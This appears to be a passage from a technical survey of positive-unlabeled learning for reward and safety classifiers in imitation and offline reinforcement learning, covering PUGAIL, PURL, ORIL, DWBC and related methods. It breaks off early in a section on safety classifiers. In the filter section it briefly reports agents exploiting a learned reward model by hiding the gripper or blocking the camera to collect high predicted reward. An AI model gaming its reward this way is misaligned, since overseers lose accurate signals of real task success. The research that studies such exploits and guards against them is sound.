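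If an engineer splits the expert set at random by state, nearly every held-out state has a close copy among the training states. A network that has memorised the demonstrations will then score well on both sets, so the held-out score won't reveal the memorisation. Splitting by whole demonstration avoids this.

### Minibatches

Each minibatch in Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm contains samples from both sets. A dataset of 50 expert states and a million rollouts can therefore be split into at most 50 minibatches, each with one expert state and 20,000 rollouts. A common alternative is to draw equal numbers from each set, such as 32 expert states and 32 rollouts.

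One pass through the million rollouts then takes 31,250 steps and uses each expert state 20,000 times on average. This doesn't change the uPU objective, in which each expert state has a weight of η/50 however often it appears. But a flexible network is updated thousands of times on each expert state and only once on each rollout, so it can memorise the expert set before it finishes a single pass through the buffer. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

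Small minibatches also make the test in the algorithm unreliable. For 32 experts and 32 rollouts, the upper bound on the probability of clipping was 0.60, but the real frequency is lower. For example, a classifier that recognises 80% of successes and accepts 20% of failures, with η = 0.5, has an average negative-class term of 0.1. If both halves of the minibatch are independent draws, the term falls below zero in roughly 13% of minibatches. With β = 0, each of these minibatches triggers a reversed step, although the term for the whole dataset is well above zero.

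Most of this noise comes from the rollouts, because in a minibatch with equal halves the rollout average has a weight of 1 and the expert average only η. Over the full dataset, however, the experts limit the precision. Using 256 rollouts with the same 32 experts would reduce the false alarm rate to under 2%. Unlabeled rollouts are plentiful, so the only drawback is extra computation at each step.

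## Rewards trained while the agent learns

The theory above assumes a fixed buffer. An agent in training keeps adding rollouts to its buffer, and the share of successes rises as it improves. Xu and Denil tested both estimators under these conditions. They used each one to train a success classifier, whose score becomes the reward, and a filter that switches off a separate reward model wherever that model is unreliable.

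### The success classifier

For the first purpose, they kept GAIL's loop and replaced the discriminator's loss. They called the version with uPU PUGAIL and the version with nnPU nn-PUGAIL. The loss of nn-PUGAIL is the nnPU estimate with −β in place of 0 inside the maximum. With the logistic loss, minimising it is the same as maximising

$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \min\left\{\frac{\beta}{\eta},\; \frac{1}{\eta}\widehat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s))] - \widehat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s))]\right\}.$$

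Each training step of nn-PUGAIL works as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of expert states and a minibatch of transitions from the rollout buffer.
2. Update the classifier with an ordinary or a reversed step, as in the algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues with γ = 1.
3. Give each sampled transition the reward −log(1−D(s′)), where s′ is the state it leads to.
4. Update the policy with these rewards, using D4PG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old experience.

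Because step 3 recomputes the reward each time, any change in the classifier also changes the rewards for experience the agent collected long ago.

The 2020 conference paper is a better basis for an implementation than the earlier preprint by Xu and Denil (2019), which swaps expert and agent states in the negative-class term of its logistic formula. The preprint's algorithm also gives the reversed step in both branches, so a program that followed it would lower the outputs on expert states and raise them on rollouts at every step.

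### The filter

The second purpose involves a reward model, a network that learns to predict reward by training on states whose true reward is known. Such a model can be badly wrong on states unlike its training data, and the agent can exploit these errors. In one of Xu and Denil's tasks, a robot arm had to lift a toy banana. The agent dropped the banana and moved the gripper out of the camera's view, but the model kept predicting a high reward. In another task, the agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

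The filter is a classifier D that separates states where the reward model r_φ is reliable from states where it is not. The agent's reward is

$$\hat{r}(s) = [D(s) > 0.5]\; r_\phi(s),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The labelled positives are the states with known rewards, because one can check the model's predictions there. The rollout buffer is again the unlabeled mixture, and η is now the share of rollout states on which the reward model is reliable. The filter trained with uPU is called PURL, and the one trained with nnPU is called nn-PURL. Apart from the new positives, the loss is the same as for the success classifier.

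### Three simulated tasks

Xu and Denil used a two-legged walker and two tasks for a simulated robot arm: lifting a banana and stacking a red block on a blue one. The demonstrations came from a policy they had trained on the true reward. For the filter, they collected trajectories with known rewards at several stages of training such a policy, from random movement to mastery. The classifiers and reward models received only camera images, which were 64 by 64 pixels for the arm. The policies received the simulator's own measurements, such as joint positions, so that differences in performance would come mainly from the reward.

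| Task | Trajectories | η, nn-PUGAIL | η, nn-PURL | β, nn-PURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

nn-PUGAIL used β = 0 on every task. The researchers chose η by trying several values and kept it fixed during training, although they note that it should rise as the policy improves.

The tolerance for nn-PURL on stacking, β = 0.7, is loose. A network could output a on every annotated state and −a on every rollout. With η = 0.7 and the logistic loss, its first reversed step would come at about a = 0.25 if β were 0, but not until about a = 1.12 if β is 0.7. By then, D would be 0.75 on annotated states and 0.25 on all rollouts, so the filter would already block every reward. The correction therefore can't have produced the good result on stacking by stopping memorisation early.

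Xu and Denil ran each method five times and published the returns only as curves with 95% confidence intervals, so the table below summarises how they describe the curves. PRL is the reward model without a filter, the ensemble takes the lowest prediction of several reward models, and PNRL uses a filter that treats all rollouts as unreliable.

| Method | Walker | Lifting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
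| GAIL, no augmentation | near-expert | overfits from the start, policy doesn't learn | no description |
| GAIL | near-expert | slower than nn-PUGAIL, with a lower peak | overfits from 10 million steps |
| PUGAIL | near-expert | no description | no description |
| nn-PUGAIL | near-expert | near-expert | highest peak, below optimal |
| PRL | stops improving early | similar to the other baselines | agent exploits the reward model |
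| PRL ensemble | good start, then declines | similar to the other baselines | no description |
| PNRL | competitive | improves, then declines | stops improving, then declines |
| PURL | competitive | similar to the other baselines | no description |
| nn-PURL | competitive | matches training on the true reward | reaches optimal performance |

The paper tests several methods but provides little evidence for comparing uPU with nnPU. On the walker, every version of the discriminator and every filter did well. On lifting, the text singles out nn-PURL and groups PURL with the methods that don't use positive-unlabeled learning. This is the paper's clearest statement that the non-negative correction helps a learned reward. The text doesn't compare PUGAIL with nn-PUGAIL on either arm task. The paper also lists settings only for the non-negative versions, so it isn't clear whether the researchers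 tuned η separately for the others.

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the images, also made a large difference. GAIL learned the arm tasks only with augmentation, and the positive-unlabeled methods used it too. The results therefore measure only what nnPU adds to augmentation.

### Looking inside the classifier

Xu and Denil tracked GAIL and nn-PUGAIL during training on the lifting task, with η = 0.5, to check whether the discriminators had overfitted. For each of four datasets, they recorded the share of states that each discriminator classified as successes.

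| Data | GAIL | nn-PUGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | correctly classified throughout | 100% |
| Held-out demonstrations | falls as training proceeds | stays at 100% |
| Held-out failures | near 0% | near 0% |
| Rollout buffer | no description | rises, then settles near η |

GAIL's discriminator had memorised its training demonstrations, while nn-PUGAIL's still recognised new ones. This is good evidence that nn-PUGAIL's discriminator did not memorise particular images, but it may still rely on a feature that all the demonstrations share.

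nnPU training pushes the accepted share towards η whatever the true share of successes, so the accepted share would have settled near 0.5 even if 80% of the buffer had been successes. Xu and Denil interpret the last row as the classifier correctly estimating the share of successes, but the row doesn't show this.

They also varied η on the lifting task and examined the classifier at the end of training. nn-PUGAIL's classifier classified almost everything as a failure when η was low, including held-out demonstrations, and almost everything as a success when η was high. At 0.5, it classified held-out demonstrations and failures correctly, and the policy performed best. For nn-PURL, 0.5 also gave the best policy, along with the smallest errors in predicted reward.

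The best η depended on the task and on the number of demonstrations. The dependence on demonstrations is odd if η is only the share of successes in the buffer, because adding demonstrations changes that share only by changing how well the agent performs. It makes more sense if η also controls how strongly training limits overfitting, as it did in the image experiments of Kiryo and colleagues. An engineer would then have to find η by comparing trained policies, which requires some measure of their true success.

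In a final test, the arm learned to lift the banana among blocks of 4 by 4 by 8 cm, whereas the demonstrations had used 5 cm cubes. A discriminator could use this difference to separate the demonstrations from the rollouts perfectly. Both nnPU methods still outperformed their counterparts that treated rollouts as negatives, and nn-PURL stayed close to optimal.

The shape of the blocks may do little harm because it is the same in every rollout, so it separates demonstrations from rollouts but not one rollout from another. Once reversed steps force the classifier to accept about half of the rollouts, another feature has to determine which half, and the position of the banana is an obvious candidate. An irrelevant feature that varies between rollouts, such as lighting in a real room, could be more harmful, but this test didn't include one.

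### The late decline

The 2019 preprint by Xu and Denil reports that nn-PUGAIL outperforms GAIL on lifting "at convergence". The conference version instead compares peak performance and adds that nn-PUGAIL "does not entirely eliminate overfitting". On both arm tasks, nn-PUGAIL's performance tends to level off and eventually decline. An engineer who trains for a fixed number of steps and keeps the last policy may therefore miss most of the reported advantage.

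Xu and Denil suggest that the cause is the constantly changing data and the system's many interacting parts, and they call choosing an adaptive η an open problem. A more specific explanation is that a fixed η eventually falls below the true share of successes, so training pushes the predictions for real successes back towards "failure".

Write η_t for the true share of successes in the buffer at time t, and keep η for the fixed setting. Suppose the classifier recognises failures perfectly but can't tell the expert's successes from the agent's, so D has one value on all successes. With the logistic loss, the uPU risk is then

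$$-\eta \log D - (\eta_t - \eta)\log(1-D).$$

If η_t is greater than η, the minimum is at D = η/η_t. If η_t is smaller, the second term becomes a subtraction and the risk has no lower bound. The non-negative correction then keeps the accepted share near η, so the classifier has to accept some failures. The table shows both effects for η = 0.5.

| True share of successes (η_t) | Failures accepted under nnPU | D on a success | Reward for a success |
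|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 44% | near 1 | high |
| 0.3 | about 29% | near 1 | high |
| 0.5 | none | near 1 | high |
| 0.6 | none | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Early in training, a reward model trained with nnPU rewards many failures. This could help if those failures are the ones that look most like successes, because the agent then has something to aim for before it first succeeds. This might be one reason nn-PUGAIL learned faster than GAIL on the lifting task, though nobody has tested it.

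Later, the reward for a success falls as the agent improves, and at η_t = 1 it equals the GAIL reward. The correction can't prevent this. In the lower half of the table, the negative-class term is positive, so the maximum has no effect and uPU and nnPU are the same.

A lower reward for every success needn't harm the policy, because successes still score above failures. A network that can tell some of the agent's successes from the expert's is a greater danger. It can reject a fraction 1 − η/η_t of the agent's successes before the negative-class term falls below zero. With η = 0.5 and η_t = 0.8, that is three successes in eight. The network would probably reject those that look least like the demonstrations, even if the difference has nothing to do with the task. The correction would not prevent GAIL's overfitting from returning for these successes.

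The results on lifting fit this explanation. The policy came close to expert performance, and the classifier still recognised held-out demonstrations but accepted only about half of the buffer. If more than half of the buffer consisted of successes by then, the classifier must have been rejecting some of them. Xu and Denil don't report the true share of successes, which depends on how much old experience the buffer keeps. Suppose the agent's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100%. At the end, successes make up 50% of a buffer that keeps everything, which matches η = 0.5, but 95% of a buffer that keeps only the last tenth.

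The walker task fits this explanation less well. Its η was only 0.25, so if most of the buffer was successful by the end, the classifier could have rejected up to three quarters of the successes. Yet nn-PUGAIL reached near-expert performance on the walker, and the decline was reported only for the arm tasks. A low η is apparently not enough to cause a decline. The agent's successes may also have to look different from the expert's, and on the walker they may not have, since GAIL did well there even without augmentation.

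On stacking, η may instead have been too high at 0.7. The policy never reached optimal performance, so the true share of successes may have stayed below 0.7 throughout. Fixing η at 0.7 would then have rewarded failures. The explanation is therefore plausible for lifting, needs an extra condition to fit the walker, and probably doesn't account for stacking.

Raising η during training would test it directly. In the preprint, Xu and Denil propose a schedule for η or a running estimate, but neither version of the paper includes an experiment with one. A person could estimate η by labelling a random sample of the buffer from time to time. With 50 independent states, the estimate would usually be within about 0.14 of the true value. The share of rollouts that the nnPU classifier accepts can't be used as the estimate, because training pushes that share towards whatever η the engineer has entered.

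An η that is too low should harm the filter less. Under the same assumptions, D on a reliable state falls to η/η_t, but the filter only checks whether D exceeds 0.5. With η at 0.5 or more, as in all the nn-PURL experiments, D stays above 0.5 until every state in the buffer is reliable. While D is above 0.5, the agent receives the full reward from the reward model, whereas in nn-PUGAIL every fall in D lowers the agent's reward. This could help to explain why nn-PURL reached optimal performance on stacking while nn-PUGAIL declined. The two methods also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

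### A larger study with mixed results

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) came close to an independent replication in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They tested the PUGAIL loss as one of seven methods for regularising the discriminator. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Five tasks involved walking or running bodies from the Gym suite, and the other five a robotic hand from the Adroit suite. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the researchers kept every 20th state and action from them.

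With the other settings sampled at random, PUGAIL did worse than methods that act inside the network, such as dropout. This was partly because PUGAIL worked best with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that Xu and Denil used. With the best settings found for each method, and results averaged over 30 runs, PUGAIL outperformed every other method on the two tasks with human demonstrations. On the other tasks that benefited from regularisation, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change, was among the best.

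The human demonstrations are important because Xu and Denil's demonstrations came from a trained policy. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators needed more regularisation with human demonstrations, probably because people have habits that a network can easily learn to recognise. This suggests nnPU could be more useful for human data than the original experiments show, but two tasks are weak evidence. In one of them, hammering a nail, some demonstrations had low returns and may have been failures, which would violate the assumption that every labelled example is positive.

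The study also compared a "bounded" and an "unbounded" version of the PUGAIL loss. The bounded version did better on the Gym tasks, but the unbounded one did much better on the Adroit tasks. If "unbounded" means that the loss is used without the maximum, which seems likely, uPU outperformed the non-negative estimator on the harder tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and Denil. Orsini and colleagues describe a loss with the maximum inside it and don't mention reversing the gradient step, so they probably tested clamping. Their discriminators also received numerical measurements, which may be harder to memorise than images.

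In the study, η = 0.7 worked well on most tasks, and discriminators learned best from the largest possible buffers of agent experience. A larger buffer also makes the share of successes change more slowly, so a fixed η should stay accurate for longer. The results don't settle the question of the late decline, because the main score averages performance over all of training.

### Later work on imperfect demonstrations

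Later work in adversarial imitation has applied similar ideas to demonstrations that mix good and bad behavior. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) reverses the roles of the two datasets, treating the agent's rollouts as the labeled class and the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture. A share α of the demonstrations resembles the agent's current behavior, and the method estimates the loss on the rest by subtracting α times the loss on rollouts from the loss on all demonstrations. It then clamps the difference so that it keeps the correct sign, as nnPU does.

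Early in training, the agent performs badly and resembles the poor demonstrations. Subtracting the poor demonstrations leaves the good ones as the target. This works only if the poor demonstrations resemble the agent's behaviour. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PN-GAIL*, give this assumption as the method's main weakness.

PN-GAIL borrows its notation for risk from Xu and Denil but uses neither uPU nor nnPU. It requires a confidence score r(s,a) for some of the demonstrated state-action pairs, which is the probability that the pair is optimal. A classifier estimates the scores for the rest. With the expert labelled 1, as above, the discriminator maximises

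$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[r\log D + (1-r)\log(1-D)\right].$$

In PN-GAIL, a demonstrated action with confidence r = 0.2 counts mostly as a negative example. An earlier method, 2IWIL, only weighted each demonstration by its confidence, so a poor action could outweigh a good one by appearing more often. If an action with confidence 0.2 appears five times as often as one with confidence 0.8, its total weight is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the other. In PN-GAIL, the reward from an optimal discriminator can't exceed −log(1−r), which is 0.22 for the poor action and 1.61 for the good one.

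PN-GAIL still treats the agent's rollouts as negative examples throughout. If every demonstration is optimal, r is always 1 and the formula becomes GAIL's, which tends to penalise the agent's own successes. PN-GAIL therefore doesn't solve the problem that Xu and Denil introduced the two estimators to address.

A version of uPU's failure appears in the classifier that 2IWIL uses to estimate the missing confidence scores. Its loss contains a subtraction, and when only 20% of the demonstrations have scores, any scored example with confidence above 0.2 gets a negative weight on one of its loss terms. Liu and colleagues point out that the classifier can then lower its loss by making its output on such an example as large as possible. They added a second, mirror-image pair of terms, which cancels out on average, and used clipping in training. The average error of the estimated scores fell on all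 six tasks, for example from 0.213 to 0.056 on a four-legged walker.

PN-GAIL achieved the highest average return over five runs on each of the six tasks. The comparison included GAIL and several methods for imperfect demonstrations, but no method based on uPU or nnPU. Two other papers from 2025 use nnPU outside adversarial imitation. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* applies it to a fixed log of experience, and *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* uses it to predict which of an agent's decisions are risky.

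## Rewards learned from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the rollout buffer is a fixed log of past episodes, and the policy learns from it without acting. The share of successes in the log never changes, so a well-chosen η stays accurate, whereas in Xu and Denil's experiments η may have become too low as the agent improved. An engineer can also estimate the share once, at the start, by watching a random sample of episodes. If a quarter of the episodes in the log succeed, a sample of 200 usually gives an estimate within 0.06 of the true share.

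A fixed log is difficult because the classifier has to score the same states it trained on. By the end of training, every success in the log has been used many times as an unlabeled example, and each time the rollout average pushed its score down. Mistakes also last longer because no new visits are added to the log. An acting agent seeks out wrongly rewarded states, and its visits then enter the buffer and lower those states' scores.

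A classifier that memorises the demonstrations gives them high reward. Unlike an acting agent, an offline policy can use this reward to learn to copy the demonstrations, if its training data includes them. However, the classifier gives the successes in the log no more reward than the failures.

### ORIL

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* contains a detailed test of uPU on fixed logs. Its method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), has three steps:

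1. Train a reward model to separate demonstration states from the unlabeled states in the log.
2. Use the model to assign a reward to every state in both sets.
3. Train a policy on both sets with critic-regularized regression (CRR), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

CRR trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward after an action. It then trains the policy to imitate a logged action only if the critic predicts more future reward for it than for the action the policy would choose.

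ORIL's reward model minimises the unbiased estimator with the logistic loss, so the negative-class term can fall below zero. The reward is D(s), which can't exceed 1, and raising the logit from 5 to 50 adds less than 0.01 to it. GAIL's reward, −log(1−D(s)), would instead grow without limit as the logit grows. Very large logits therefore do little harm in ORIL, and the main danger is that successes in the log receive low rewards.

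ORIL relies on two other safeguards. It uses data augmentation, as Xu and Denil also did, and it trains the reward model on only half of the unlabeled episodes, although the policy and critic use all of them.

### The logs and the choice of η

The researchers built their datasets from existing logs. Each of four block-manipulation tasks had 8,000 episodes from a simulated robot arm, recorded as 64-by-64-pixel images. An episode counted as a success if at least half of its steps earned the true reward. Each success had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, and all other episodes went into the unlabeled set. This gave 161 demonstrations for the Box task, 189 each for Insertion and Slide, and 298 for Stack banana.

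Nine simulated-body tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite had much smaller expert sets. For these tasks, the researchers drew about a tenth of the episodes in the top 20% by reward as demonstrations. Fish swim had 1 demonstration in 200 episodes, and Humanoid run had 53 in 3,000.

The experiments draw demonstrations at random from the successes in the log, which satisfies the assumption that the expert set represents all successes. Human demonstrations would rarely satisfy it, so the experiments favour uPU in this respect.

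The setting of η was less favourable. The paper uses 0.5 throughout, although it puts the share of successes in the manipulation logs at about 25%, and the selection rule leaves about 18% in the control suite. The 25% figure is doubtful because it implies 2,000 successes, and one sixteenth of those would be 125 demonstrations, whereas the actual demonstration counts imply success shares between 32% and 60%. On Stack banana, 0.5 may even have been slightly too low.

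Suppose η is set to 0.5 but the true share is 25%. With unlimited data and the logistic loss, the best uPU classifier has D(s) = η p_p(s)/p(s), capped at 1, where p_p is the density of expert states and p is the density of states in the log. A plain classifier that treats the log as negative has D(s) = p_p(s)/(p_p(s) + p(s)). For episodes of equal length, these classifiers give the following rewards.

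| Where the state occurs | Plain classifier | uPU, η = 0.5 | uPU, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in successful episodes | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally often in all episodes, such as the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Only in failed episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three classifiers rank the states in the same order, but uPU widens the gap between a clear success and the start of an episode from 0.30 to 0.50, even with the wrong η. The right η would widen it to 0.75.

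As in online training, setting η too high would make nnPU accept some failures. Here it would accept a third of them if it accepts every success. The same η doesn't force uPU to accept failures.

### What the PU loss added

Each method was trained three times on the manipulation tasks, and the table gives the average returns on two of them. TRAIL replaces the uPU loss with a penalty for distinguishing demonstrations from other episodes by their first ten frames.

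| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| CRR with flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| CRR with a plain reward model | 173 | 232 |
| CRR with a uPU reward model (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| CRR with a TRAIL reward model | 224 | 178 |
| CRR with the true rewards | 312 | 300 |

Flat rewards are 1 in every demonstration state and 0 everywhere else, which is what a memorising classifier would produce. On Slide, training on them gave a much worse policy than cloning the demonstrations. A likely reason is that the critic can't distinguish good actions from bad ones in episodes where every reward is 0, so CRR copies both. On Stack banana, flat rewards did about as well as cloning the whole log.

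The plain reward model used the same augmentation and data split as the uPU model, so the difference between them measures the effect of the PU loss. The PU loss raised the return by 41 on Slide and 25 on Stack banana, each about three times the standard deviation across runs. The plain model did worse on three of the four tasks.

These results show that uPU without clipping can improve a reward model that has other safeguards. They don't show whether uPU needs those safeguards, because every trained reward model had them. They also don't show whether clipping would have helped further or made the other safeguards unnecessary, because there was no nnPU version to compare. A fair test would choose η separately for each estimator, since nnPU with η = 0.5 might have forced the reward model to classify failures as successes.

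Two experiments on the control suite changed the true share of successes while η stayed at 0.5. In one, the researchers doubled the size of four logs by adding episodes from poor policies, which cut the share of top episodes from about 18% to 9%. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. In the second experiment, they enlarged the expert set until it contained every top episode, which left none in the log. ORIL performed about equally well throughout.

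ORIL thus tolerates a large overestimate of η, as the calculation above suggests for a classifier without clipping. But these experiments compared ORIL only with cloning, so they don't show how much the PU loss contributed.

### Splitting the log

Training the reward model on half of the log protects against one kind of memorising, where the model learns to reject each success in its training half individually but scores new successes correctly. Successes in the other half still earn a reward near 1. The critic is trained on similar successful states from both halves, some with a reward of 0 and some with 1, so it still learns that these states are better than failures. Without the split, every success in the log would earn 0.

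The split doesn't help if the network accepts only the demonstrations it has seen, because it then rejects the new half too. Augmentation is meant to address this case.

Giving up half of the unlabeled data does little harm to the reward model. If we count episodes as independent samples, with 189 demonstrations and η = 0.25, the error measure χ from the section on sample sizes rises from 0.048 to 0.052.

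An engineer could go further by training two reward models, one on each half, and scoring each half with the model trained on the other. No success would then get its reward from a model trained on it as an unlabeled example. The demonstrations would still get their rewards from models trained on them, unless the engineer split those too, which is impossible with only one demonstration. The ORIL paper reports that a few alternatives to its split were tried, without describing them, and that the simple version was sufficient to prevent overconfident rewards.

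On Insertion, with the same 189 demonstrations, ORIL improved as the log grew and eventually reached expert level. Since the effect on χ is small and the expert set limits the precision of the estimate, most of this gain probably came from giving the policy and critic more experience to learn from.

### Later methods

Four later methods also apply positive-unlabeled learning to fixed data. DWBC, from *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), uses a classifier to set how strongly a policy should imitate each logged action. PUBC, from *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), filters a log and trains a policy to imitate what remains. RWS, from *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, selects practice goals for a robot. C-BPO, from *Personalizing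 LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adapts a language model to one person's writing.

| Method | Loss | What it clips | η used | True share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIL | uPU | nothing | 0.5 | about 0.25 by the paper's estimate |
| DWBC | uPU | the output D, to between 0.1 and 0.9 | set by hand | depends on the log |
| PUBC | ordinary classification | nothing | none | 0.25 to 0.5 |
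| Baselines for PUBC | uPU and nnPU | the negative-class term, in nnPU only | 0.004 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| RWS | nnPU | the negative-class term | 0.5 | unknown |
| C-BPO | rescaled nnPU | the negative-class term | estimated from the data | no literal value |

All of them use the logistic loss.

### Weighting imitation directly

DWBC uses no reward model or critic. It trains a policy to imitate all the data, weighting each action by a function of D. The weight is 1/(1−D) for a logged action and α − η/(D(1−D)) for a demonstrated one, where the engineer chooses the constant α. Xu and colleagues derive these weights by having the policy work against the classifier, which they expect to make the classifier more robust.

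Keeping the classifier's output D between 0.1 and 0.9 limits a logged action's weight to between 1.1 and 10. This limits the classifier's influence on the policy but doesn't stop the classifier from memorising. If it scores every logged action at 0.1, they all get a weight of 1.1, and the policy clones successes and failures equally.

Even with a perfect classifier, the limit makes the policy imitate bad actions. If a tenth of the logged actions are good, their total weight is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the total weight of the bad ones is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, so half of the imitation of the log goes to bad actions. The code that Xu and colleagues released has an example setting with one demonstration and a log of 200 expert and 2,000 random trajectories, which is close to this case if all trajectories are equally long. The lower limit on α also matters because, with η = 0.5, an α below about 5.6 can give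 a demonstrated action a negative weight, which trains the policy to avoid it.

DWBC's classifier also receives the log-probability that the policy assigns to the action. Xu and colleagues explain why with an example in which the demonstrations cover only the ends of expert trajectories and the log covers their beginnings. The expert's behaviour in the log is then hard to recognise from states and actions alone. Such demonstrations violate the assumption that the expert set represents all successes. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) objects that, with this input, the classifier no longer necessarily estimates how often the expert visits each state and action.

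Independent results for DWBC are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested it on twelve logs with η = 0.5. Its total score was 8.70, compared with 5.55 for cloning everything and 9.76 for their own method. It performed poorly in the tests reported in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), which proposes a competing method.

Other papers have reused the unclipped loss. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) supplements it with generated training data, partly because classifiers of this kind overfit easily. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds a second copy of the loss for undesirable demonstrations.

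### Two methods that clip the negative-class term

RWS trains a robot to reach many goals. It pairs logged actions with goals drawn at random from the log, but the robot can't reach many of these goals from where it is. A classifier therefore estimates which goals are reachable, and training uses those more often. The classifier's positive examples are goals the robot reached later in the same trajectory, and its unlabeled examples are the random pairs.

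The classifier's only input is the critic's value for the pair, so it has two parameters and can't memorise individual examples. As with the linear models in earlier sections, clipping may therefore make little difference. Because η is 0.5, clipping could still take effect if fewer than half of the random goals are reachable, and it would then make the classifier accept some unreachable goals. The paper states that this kind of error is preferable. The sampling weight is proportional to e^D, so a goal with D = 1 appears at most 2.7 times as often as one with D = 0, which also limits the damage from a bad classifier.

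The loss printed in the paper has a sign error. It takes the maximum of zero and a difference of logarithms that is negative whenever the negative-class term is positive. Code that implemented this loss would ignore the unlabeled examples in normal training and include them only when that term fell below zero. The paper's plot of the trained classifier looks sensible, so the researchers' code probably has the correct form.

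RWS raised the average score of one offline algorithm from 32.8 to 49.4 on a task where a robot hand rotates a block. The paper compares RWS with other ways of weighting the data but not with a uPU or plain classifier, so the result doesn't show what nnPU contributed.

C-BPO treats one user's past texts as positives and other users' texts as unlabeled. Simply training the language model to avoid the other texts would also suppress general writing skills that all users share. Written with η for the paper's α, the loss is

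$$\widehat{R}_p^+ + \frac{1}{1-\eta}\max\left\{0,\; \widehat{R}_u^- - \eta\,\widehat{R}_p^-\right\}.$$

The output g(s) measures how much more probable the trained model makes a text than the original model did, relative to a moving baseline. Dividing by 1−η gives the two classes equal weight. The loss uses plain clamping, without a reversed step.

None of the unlabeled texts come from the target user, so η has no literal true value here. Ma and colleagues interpret it as the overlap between users' preferences and estimate it before training. They train a separate classifier to tell the target user's texts from other users' texts, then divide its average score on the other users' texts by its average score on held-out texts from the target user. Average scores of 0.2 and 0.8 would give η = 0.25. In their tests, the best η was higher when the other users resembled the target user, and the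 estimate was close to the best value for randomly chosen users.

C-BPO's generated texts overlapped more with what the user had written than those of BCO, a similar method that treats the other users' texts as negatives. C-BPO scored 0.269 on abstracts and 0.198 on news headlines, compared with 0.231 and 0.179 for BCO. C-BPO also calculates the baseline differently than BCO does, so the PU loss may not account for the whole gain. The comparison doesn't include a version of C-BPO without the maximum.

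### uPU and nnPU side by side

Of these papers, only the one by Wang and colleagues compares uPU and nnPU directly. The task was to find one expert's trajectories in a log from several sources. Their method, PUBC, needs neither estimator because it creates negatives by pairing states with actions from other moments or with random actions. It trains an ordinary classifier, uses the trajectories the classifier accepts as the new positives, and repeats. On a log with 1,198 expert and 1,197 other trajectories, it found 200 expert trajectories in the first round and 1,194 by the fourth, with 9 false positives.

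The table gives the average accuracy for each group of logs.

| Logs | uPU | nnPU | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated three-fingered robot | 88.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| Real three-fingered robot | 79.1% | 77.4% | 99.6% |
| Simulated four-legged walker | 98.9% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Simulated humanoid | 92.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |

uPU was ahead on seven of the twelve logs and nnPU on five. Wang and colleagues see no significant difference between them. They suggest that nnPU may lose useful detail by forbidding negative weights on positive examples, but nnPU limits only the negative-class term as a whole.

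The setting of η is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues used 0.4%, the size of their labelled set relative to the log, but the expert's true share of the log was between a quarter and a half. With such a small η, the subtraction has almost no effect, and both estimators come close to treating the whole log as negative.

Clipping also starts very late when η is small. For the earlier memorising network with outputs of a and −a, the negative-class term falls below zero at about a = 0.64 when η is 0.4, but only at about a = 4.1 when η is 0.004. At a = 4.1, D is 0.98 on the expert examples and 0.02 on the log, so the network has already memorised the labels.

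The baselines are also in doubt because the printed formulas for uPU and nnPU take the unlabeled average over a set whose symbol elsewhere in the paper means the artificial negatives. If the code does the same, neither baseline learned from the log as intended. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about the value of clipping. Since the true source of every trajectory is known, rerunning both baselines on the log itself with η set to its true value would give a much more informative comparison.

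## Safety classifiers and the choice of the labelled class

People demonstrate a task by doing it correctly, so the labelled class for a reward classifier is nearly always successes. For a safety classifier, the engineer can label either safe behaviour, using demonstrations, or unsafe behaviour, using crashes, falls and user complaints. The agent's rollouts are the unlabeled mixture in both cases. The estimators also have the same form, but a failure that makes the classifier reject safe behaviour under one choice makes it accept unsafe behaviour under the other.

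### Timid agents and missed dangers

Suppose 5% of the rollout states are unsafe. A memorising classifier, which accepts only its labelled training examples, then makes these errors:

| Labelled class | Verdict on new states | Dangers missed | Safe states rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | all unsafe | none | all | 95% |
| Unsafe | all safe | all | none | 5% |

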